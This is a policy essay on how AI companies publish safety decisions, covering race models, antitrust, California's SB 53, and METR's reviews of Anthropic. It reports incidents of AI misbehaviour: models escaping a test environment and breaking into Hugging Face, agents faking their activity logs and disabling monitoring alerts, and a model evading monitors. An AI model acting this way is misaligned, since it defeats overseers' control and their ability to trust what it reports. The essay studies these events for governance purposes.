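Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The pause came after other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that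 hosts AI models.

OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that it now believed Astra had reached the Critical level and that it planned to release the model "soon". It also disclosed that the large training run had restarted on 28 August. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days".

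Anthropic launched updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models. It said their safeguards would interfere with medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. At the same time, OpenAI was warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported both announcements together.

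The timing does not show that either company was reacting to the other. Anthropic's customers had complained about cost, data sharing and refusals, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. What can be established is what any competitor could have learned:

| What OpenAI published | Possible use to a rival | Use to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August: Astra may be at the Critical level | Expect a strong cybersecurity model and perhaps hurry its own | Early warning for defenders |
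| 18 August: the largest training run is on hold | Guess that OpenAI's later models will slip | Evidence that OpenAI slowed down |
| 18 August: new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitors | Estimate OpenAI's costs, or the cost of copying the safeguard | A sign of how much OpenAI is spending on it |
| 1 September: the run restarted on 28 August | Start estimating when the next model will arrive | A date to compare with the new security rules |
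| 1 September: Astra's safeguards will cause "friction" | Court customers who dislike interruptions | A warning to users |

OpenAI could have withheld the restart date with little harm to the public. It could have written that the run restarted only after the new security requirements were in place, and given the date once the resulting model was on sale. Until then, it could have called the date a trade secret, which California's SB 53 lets companies redact. Delaying the warning of 7 August would have made it much less useful, because defenders needed it before the release.

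Saying "soon" was a reasonable compromise because it let the public know that a release was near without giving rivals a date to plan around. Astra arrived so quickly, though, that rivals could hardly have acted on a date.

On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that in tests the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. A competitor's sales staff could quote this to nervous customers. If the competitor publishes nothing similar about its own model, OpenAI may look less safe because it disclosed more.

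### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how knowledge about rivals affects safety when several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of a disaster, which harms everyone, is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

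Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. In the most hostile case, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, so it cares only about its own chance of winning safely.

In a race between two such teams, A and B, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In this example, A's capability is 0.7 and B's is 0.5.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Each then has a 50% chance of winning and a 25% chance of winning safely. Cutting its safety level to 0.4 would raise a team's chance of winning to 59.5% but lower its chance of winning safely to 23.8%. Raising it to 0.6 would also lower the team's chance of winning safely, to 24.3%. Neither team has a reason to change, so A wins with a 50% chance of disaster.

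If each team knows only its own capability, it does best by setting its safety level at half that capability. A chooses 0.35 and B chooses 0.25. A still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 65%.

If both capabilities are public, A knows that it leads by only 0.2. If A chose a safety level above 0.2, B could overtake it by choosing almost no safety. A therefore chooses just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster is just over 80%.

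| What each team knows | Risk of disaster in this race | Average risk over all such races |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 50% | 50% |
| Only its own | 65% | 67% |
| Both | About 80% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, but in this example the average rises only when teams learn about themselves. An AI company already knows roughly what its own models can do, so the last two rows are the relevant comparison for a decision record. Publishing both teams' capabilities makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer, and here the two effects cancel out. If the range of capabilities were twice as wide, from 0 to 2, the three averages would be 0%, 33% and 42%, and publication would increase the risk.

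These percentages are not estimates for the real industry. The model has one race and one winner, whereas several AI companies can sell good products at the same time, and safety work sometimes makes a product better. The teams in the model also choose their safety levels simultaneously, so neither can respond to the other's caution.

### When knowledge makes a race safer

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2022) developed this kind of model further in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They found that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk. Teams have more reason to cut corners if they discover they are close, and less if they discover they are far apart, because then the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the others have little hope of catching up.

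In the example above, if A has a capability of 0.7 and doesn't know B's, the risk is 65% whenever A wins. If B's capability becomes public and turns out to be 0.1, A has a lead of 0.6 and can choose that much safety, so the risk falls to 40%. Disclosure lowers the risk if A's lead is more than 0.35 and raises it if the lead is smaller.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors also varied how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a team's chance of winning. In the original model, the slightest lead guarantees victory. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The race to sell chatbots is probably not very decisive, since a customer can switch to a better chatbot next month. A race to build the first AI that can do all of a company's research might be much more decisive, and Anthropic's main commitments about competitors concern roughly this kind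 of AI.

Rivals learn most from a decision record when it covers an unreleased model, because they can test a model themselves once it is on sale. This suggests caution about publishing exact test scores before release when the leading companies are close. A company could report only that a model might have crossed a threshold requiring stronger safeguards, as OpenAI did on 7 August, and publish the scores at launch. Rivals would still learn that the model was strong, but they would find it harder to tell whether they were slightly ahead or behind.

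### Making restraint visible

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield consider how companies might come to trust each other, which the race models mostly leave out. They describe safety as a collective action problem in which every company might prefer that all of them take more care, but each fears losing business if it goes first.

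They list five things that make a company more likely to cooperate:

- It is confident that the others will cooperate.
- It gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- It loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- It gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
- It suffers badly if nobody cooperates.

A public record of safety decisions mainly affects how much a company trusts its rivals to be careful. If it can see that they are delaying models and paying for safeguards, it has less reason to fear that it will lose the market by being careful itself. It can also notice sooner if they stop, which limits its losses.

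Whether publishing a safety decision helps therefore depends on what the rival reading it wants. A company that would like to slow down if others did could take OpenAI's August pause as reassurance, while one that wanted to win at any cost could treat the same two weeks as a chance to catch up.

On paper, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety measures, but only if it has "strong evidence" that all those with highly capable models can make a strong case for their safety. The promise may never apply if those competitors keep their safeguards secret. Anthropic says commitments like these could help avoid an accidental race to the bottom if companies invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety work.

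Publishing commercially sensitive details can help a safeguard spread. Competitors can learn something about OpenAI's expenses from its figure of 20% for the cost of monitoring. But Anthropic has promised to match a better safeguard only if it can do so at a similar cost, which it can't judge without knowing roughly what the competitor pays. Publishing a safeguard's cost may encourage imitation more than publishing how it works.

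A company's word is weak evidence, however, even when the company is sincere. OpenAI had been monitoring its models before the Hugging Face incident, but not in every test and training run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the model that escaped was one OpenAI wasn't monitoring, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A competitor that had read only that OpenAI monitored its models would have had the wrong impression. To reassure a rival, a company needs to state in its entry what a safeguard covers and, preferably, have someone outside the company check it.

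A statement such as "We stopped training for two weeks, and an outside reviewer confirmed it" would give a rival most of the reassurance it needs without naming the model or giving its release date.

### When a public announcement becomes a signal

Companies that encourage each other to slow down may face problems under competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can legally make the same decision independently, but they can also form an illegal agreement without meeting in private.

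The standard example is the Airline Tariff Publishing case. In December 1992 the US Justice Department sued eight airlines and the company they jointly owned to distribute their fares to travel agents' computers. It alleged that the airlines had used this system to negotiate. An airline would enter a higher fare that took effect some weeks later, then wait to see whether its competitors entered the same increase. The fare went up if they did, and otherwise the airline could postpone or withdraw the increase before anyone had paid it. Airlines could also attach codes linking fares on different routes, so an airline could offer to end a discount on a rival's important route in return for the rival ending a discount on one of the airline's own important routes.

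The airlines settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the announcements were illegal. The settlements, completed in 1994, largely stopped the airlines from announcing fare increases in advance. Travellers could in principle see the future fares too, but the Justice Department thought the announcements helped the airlines much more than travellers.

A single announcement can also lead to legal action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts for newspapers. Its chief executive had told investors on a conference call how the company would end a price war if its only major competitor cooperated. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude and did not need to show that the competitor had accepted.

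By these standards, "We will release Model K to paying customers on 14 April" is fairly safe, because customers can use the date and the statement contains no request to competitors. "We will hold Model K until July if other companies hold theirs" looks much more like the airlines' provisional fares. Unfortunately, conditional promises also best solve the problem Askell and her co-authors describe, because they let a company be careful without the risk of being careful alone. Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors' safety measures is also conditional, but it concerns the quality of safeguards and doesn't propose a shared release date.

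Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this justification, holding that the engineers were not entitled to decide that competition itself was bad for the public.

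Chatbot subscribers raised similar concerns in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

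The subscribers will have to show more than that several executives publicly expressed the same opinion. US law also generally protects companies that ask the government to act, even when they ask together and would profit from the result. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government measures to control the pace of development, which is ordinary lobbying of this kind. It also calls for "collective action among frontier labs", which would be harder to defend if the companies went ahead without the government. In early September, OpenAI released its most capable model and Anthropic reduced how often its safeguards interrupted customers. These events don't look much like a slowdown, but they don't rule out an agreement about something else.

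A decision record could help either side in such a case. OpenAI's post of 7 August ties its restrictions on Astra to test results from the previous few days, which is good evidence that the company acted for its own reasons. An entry that explained a delay by citing what the company expected competitors to do would help the subscribers' lawyers. But OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to publish comparisons with competitors if they rely on them to justify a risky decision, and their lawyers may prefer to keep those comparisons vague. Antitrust regulators could issue guidance making clear that a company may publish a comparison of existing safeguards that leaves out rivals' future release dates.

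## California's SB 53: what is published and what is reported in confidence

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish some safety information and to report other information to the government in confidence. In effect, different parts of a developer's decision record go to different readers. A developer's lawyers may want to keep its safety decisions vague, but under this law the choice is not entirely theirs.

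### Who gets what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Reader | What the reader gets | When | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework | Reviewed yearly; important changes published with reasons within 30 days | Large developers |
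| Public | Report on a new model, with its release date, intended uses and restrictions | By release | All frontier developers |
| Public | Summaries of the model's risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | By release | Large developers |
| Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | All frontier developers |
| Police or another suitable authority | Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours of discovery | All frontier developers |
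| Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Large developers |
| Legislature and governor | Anonymised, aggregated information about incidents | Yearly from 2027 | Office of Emergency Services |

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Companies submit their confidential reports through a portal run by the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the portal. These reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist can't obtain them through a records request.

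An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish risk assessments for models they use only internally. A late amendment made those assessments confidential, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the changes. The amendment keeps rivals and thieves from learning about an unreleased model, but it also means the public may not know the model exists.

The officials who read the internal-use summaries may not be able to do much with them. Only the Attorney General can sue a company for violating SB 53. The law expressly lets the Office of Emergency Services share incident reports with other parts of government, but it has no similar provision for the summaries. The office must also restrict the summaries to people with a specific need to know.

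A large developer that breaks the law, or its own framework, can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The late amendments cut this from $10 million. Because of this and other changes, Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the bill. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but the clause on fines doesn't mention these developers.

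If a company published reports only on models above the 10^26 threshold, rivals would learn roughly how much computing power each one had taken. The law accepts a system card in place of a separate report, so a company can avoid this by publishing a system card for every model.

### What counts as an incident

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
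- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

If a thief used the gap at Halden to copy Model K's weights, the imaginary company would not have to report the theft to the Office of Emergency Services unless it led to serious harm. If the company was listed in New York, though, it would probably have to tell its shareholders within days of judging the theft material, so investors could hear about it before California's emergency officials did.

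Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" in the definition. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like deceiving the developer, and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, not one designed to provoke deception, so the office presumably thought that the deception had not increased catastrophic risk enough. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had let in.

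A low threshold makes more sense for confidential reports than for public ones, because rivals and attackers are not supposed to see the confidential ones. The main drawbacks are the demands on officials' time and the risk that someone will break into their files. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

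OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The state released its next steps towards mandatory standards in November.

### Redacting a security exception and a release date

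A company may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers should usually be able to tell, then, whether the company claims a security reason or a commercial one.

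SB 53 doesn't specifically require companies to publish security exceptions, so how it applies to the Halden waiver depends on the company's framework. If the company promises in its framework that two employees will approve every copy of the model weights, it breaks the law as soon as it waives the rule. It could change the framework first, but it would then have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. For a change made on 3 March, the deadline would be 2 April, almost three months before the gap closed.

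The company could redact the most dangerous details and publish something like this:

> We have allowed one temporary exception to our rules for protecting model weights. [Site, control and end date removed to protect our cybersecurity.]

The Attorney General would then know there was a full version to ask for. But if the framework had promised only that two employees would "normally" approve each copy, the company could probably have waived the rule without changing or publishing anything.

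The 30-day limit is also looser than Anthropic's earlier promise to publish changes before they took effect. Under SB 53 alone, Anthropic could have waited until 13 June 2025 to publish its new footnote about insiders, three weeks after it released Claude Opus 4.

The company has little need to redact the release date. Its report on Model K must include the date, but the report isn't due until the release. If the company waits until 14 April to publish the report, rivals get no warning from it. Unfortunately, software makers also lose the six weeks' notice that the model can find flaws in their products.

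Companies can't avoid the report by releasing a model only to selected customers, since the law counts this as deployment. But they can give a model to outside evaluators without publishing anything.

### The argument over trade secrets

Two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, Hattingh (2025) warned in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that companies could use trade-secret claims to make such transparency laws largely ineffective. Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and its secrecy is commercially valuable. This could include a testing procedure or even the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability.

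Some of these claims would be valid, which makes the problem harder. Suppose the imaginary company invents a cheap way to test whether Model K can find software flaws, and a competitor could copy the test after hearing the basic idea. The company could have a good legal reason to redact the whole test, and readers would be unable to judge the result. Hattingh also expects companies to make doubtful claims, because a claim stands unless somebody successfully challenges it.

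AI companies do have valuable secrets, as Hattingh accepts, and few would invest in better tests if they had to give them to competitors. SB 53 allows only "necessary" redactions, and the Attorney General can sue a large developer that publishes a noncompliant document. The law gives the Attorney General no routine access to unredacted documents, but the office can demand evidence when it investigates. It served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026, according to the California Office of the Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

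This makes an outrageous redaction risky, but it does less to deter a merely convenient one. The Attorney General needs some reason to investigate, and a blacked-out paragraph marked "trade secret" gives little reason. Hattingh proposed two rules that SB 53 does not include. Companies would have to submit their redactions to the state, which could contest them, and they could not hide information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk merely because it is a trade secret.

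Adding them later could be difficult. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court considered pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency had promised to keep some of it confidential, and the court held that publishing that data would be a taking. Data that Monsanto submitted after the promise ended had no such protection. Hattingh fears that AI companies will treat the redaction clauses in laws like SB 53 as a similar promise.

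xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is already making a related argument against another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It says the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech, as Bahrad Sokhansanj explains for the Institute for Law & AI. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries instead of suing. The case is now on appeal, and the Open Markets Institute expects the result to influence other transparency laws.

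There doesn't seem to be a public count of what companies redacted under SB 53 in 2026, and a count would probably miss much of what they withheld. The law requires summaries of risk assessments, and leaving an awkward detail out of a summary isn't a redaction. The company doesn't have to describe or justify the omission, provided the summary isn't misleading.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

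The first prominent accusation under SB 53 concerned a model release rather than a redaction. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the release with the framework and concluded that OpenAI had broken its own rules.

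The framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that a High rating for cybersecurity triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it calls long-range autonomy. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so it was confident it had complied.

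OpenAI's reply depends partly on what the framework meant. The company acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. That was too late for outsiders to question the interpretation before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

OpenAI's reply also depends on what GPT-5.3-Codex could do. The company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy. Outsiders can debate the framework's wording, but they can't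 properly check OpenAI's judgement of the model without access to its tests and internal discussions.

SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but the law has no such excuse for failing to follow the framework. OpenAI could therefore be liable if a court decided that the framework did require the extra safeguards, even if the company had sincerely believed otherwise.

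No court seems to have considered the question so far. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no fine or ruling on the complaint appears to have followed by early December. Using only published documents, The Midas Project did get OpenAI to defend its interpretation in public. Those documents contained little that would help an attacker, because the disputed safeguards were meant to control the model, not to keep thieves out.

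The complaint roughly fits a prediction in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group argued that, without a systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that an earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The legislature dropped that requirement.

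### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He accuses the company of deceiving the public about its safety and creating a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Boone's report doesn't mention SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

Part of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. In October, OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites both and also complains of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent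 reports since the hack.

Bonta would have had less to quote from a company that had kept quiet about such findings. This disadvantage of publishing exists even if no rival or attacker reads the document, and it gives companies a reason to publish only what SB 53 requires. But keeping quiet is also risky, because prosecutors may find the same facts in subpoenaed emails and argue that the company hid them.

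### Anonymity among a few companies

From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must write an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies. Johnson (2025), a reporter at CalMatters, pointed out that the public will therefore not learn which models were involved. The report itself may not reveal this, but only a handful of companies train models this large, so readers may be able to work it out using other information they have.

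Suppose the report describes an incident without naming the company, and only five companies could have had it. If a journalist calls all five and four truthfully deny it, the journalist has identified the fifth, even if it refuses to comment. SB 53 makes this inference by exclusion more reliable by forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Competitors can use knowledge of their own incidents to narrow down where the others happened. If the report counts two incidents and a company knows that exactly one was its own, the other must have happened at one of its four rivals. Any detail about the date or the kind of model would help the company work out which one.

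Official statisticians often deal with this problem by withholding any figure based on fewer than about three businesses. Critical safety incidents should be rare, so under a similar rule the office might have almost nothing to publish in most years. Combining all kinds of incident into one total, such as "two incidents occurred in 2026", would do little to help anyone prevent another. The Attorney General's annual summary of whistleblower reports, also due from 2027, could identify employees in the same way, because only a small team may have known about a particular danger.

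A company's name is usually much less useful to an attacker than the details of what went wrong, but the public can't hold anyone responsible without it. Anonymity therefore protects a company's reputation more than its security. The best argument for anonymity is that companies have some discretion in judging whether an incident meets the definition, and they might more often decide that it doesn't if they expected to be named in the report.

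### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The version Hattingh examined in 2025 would also have let the state's attorney general and homeland security division ask for a company's unredacted safety framework. California's legislature included a similar power in SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

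Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs gives the EU's AI Office its full framework and a detailed report on each new model covered by the code's safety chapter. It has to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and it may leave out sensitive details. The AI Office can therefore compare the published summaries with the full text, which no California official receives automatically. But a group like the Midas Project could have less information, because the exact wording of a company's promise might never become public.

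The code also treats the theft of model weights as a serious incident, even if nobody has been harmed yet. If the imaginary company had signed the code, it would be expected to tell the AI Office about the theft at Halden within five days of discovering it.

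## Delayed, sealed and independently checked records

SB 53 and the European code give different readers different parts of a company's record. A company can also reveal less by publishing an entry later, or by letting an independent group read what the public can't. Or it can seal an entry, which means publishing a code now that it can later use to prove nobody has changed the text.

### Waiting until the gap has closed

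METR points out that responsible disclosure need not be immediate. People who find a software flaw usually wait before announcing it, and an AI company can likewise wait before announcing what its models can do. On this view, the imaginary company could say nothing about the Halden waiver until 1 July, then publish the full entry.

When a company delays publishing a decision, outsiders lose the chance to object while their objection could still change something. This matters more if the company can't undo the decision. It can stop selling a model or using it internally, which ends the risk from those uses. But once it has trained a model, somebody can steal the weights even if the company never uses them.

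| Decision | What the company can undo later | What outsiders lose by hearing late |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access to Model K | It can withdraw the model, but not repair harm already done | The chance to press for better filters |
| Waive the second approval at Halden | It can restore the rule, but not recover copied weights | The chance to object while the gap is open |
| Train a more dangerous model | It can delete the weights, if nobody has copied them | A say in whether the model should exist |
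| Let anyone download Model K's weights | Nothing | Any chance to prevent it |

Delaying publication of the waiver is therefore reasonable, provided that nobody takes advantage of the delay. The company should tell someone outside about the decision, even if only in confidence, before it trains a more dangerous model or releases its weights.

If the company publishes each exception only once it closes, one that stays open will never be published. The company should set a publication deadline when it grants each exception. If the gap is still open at the deadline, the company can at least publish the exception's age without naming the site.

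Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, belatedly disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against help with biological weapons had not run on a large number of conversations with contractors. The Next Web gave the total in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and finding it changed a past risk rating.

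While the filters were off, contractors could have learned from an announcement that they could ask forbidden questions. That reason for secrecy mostly ended in April, four months before the report came out. In the meantime, the public was relying on an incorrect rating. But no rule about delay could have made Anthropic publish a gap it didn't know about, so someone outside the company also needs to check for gaps.

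### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Since 2025, METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. It takes no payment for this, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the full text and the version it planned to publish. It asked METR to comment publicly on four things:

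1. What kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much.
2. Whether the stated reasons were right.
3. Whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's.
4. Whether any removed passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR thought the redactions were reasonable. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could be fairly sure the rest of the text was complete.

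The review also corrected a mistake. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the reasoning that people monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. A member of the public could not have prompted this correction, because Anthropic's original answer was confidential.

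The next report had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted all five but made two small complaints. Anthropic had cited "public safety reasons" for removing one passage when it should also have cited operational security, and it could have published part of another with little downside.

A later report contained no marked redactions, but it relied on evidence that Anthropic had left out, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk was very low but finds the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

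Most of that evidence came from a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer on offer was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But five had first given higher answers, and when Anthropic contacted them to clarify, one never directly answered the question. METR learned this from private correspondence and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

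### When the reviewer can't show the evidence

Anthropic had the right to veto these reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic still had that right in October 2026, but that it made no redactions to that review and METR did not change its conclusions. Knowing about a veto may influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it.

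Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

The results appeared on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns readers that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

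Some of what Anthropic had kept private was probably not very useful to rivals. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said that exceeding twofold overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. That information would hardly have helped a competitor build a better model, but it would have given the public a more accurate idea of how close Anthropic was to a threshold it cared about.

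The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public learned this nearly four months later. If AI keeps shortening the time between models, a delay of that length could cover most of a model's development.

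The other redactions are harder to judge. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, but readers have to trust METR's account of what the evidence showed.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, so they mainly learn about each other's safety work from public documents. Secrecy can therefore stop good safeguards from spreading. Cotra also worries that if evaluators publish only verdicts, outsiders won't be able to tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

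Independent reviewers can also leak information. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. An AI company can reduce this risk by letting reviewers read the most dangerous documents only on the company's computers.

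### Public and restricted audits of US agencies

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has long issued some security audits in two versions, one restricted and one public. In June 2018 it issued a restricted report on computer security at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The report made 195 recommendations, 184 of them about technical controls. In December 2018 GAO published a version without the sensitive details.

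The public version gave these totals and reported that the CDC had carried out 102 of the 184 technical recommendations. Readers could see that the agency had serious problems and had fixed a little over half of them, but an attacker could not tell which remained. An AI company's reviewer could report security exceptions in the same way.

GAO also has more power than METR. It has a legal right to federal agencies' records. An agency can advise GAO on what is too sensitive to publish, but it can't veto GAO's findings or end the arrangement if it dislikes them. METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

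### Sealing three decisions for a year

A company can keep its record secret and still make it harder to rewrite by using a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable text from its code or to find two texts with the same code.

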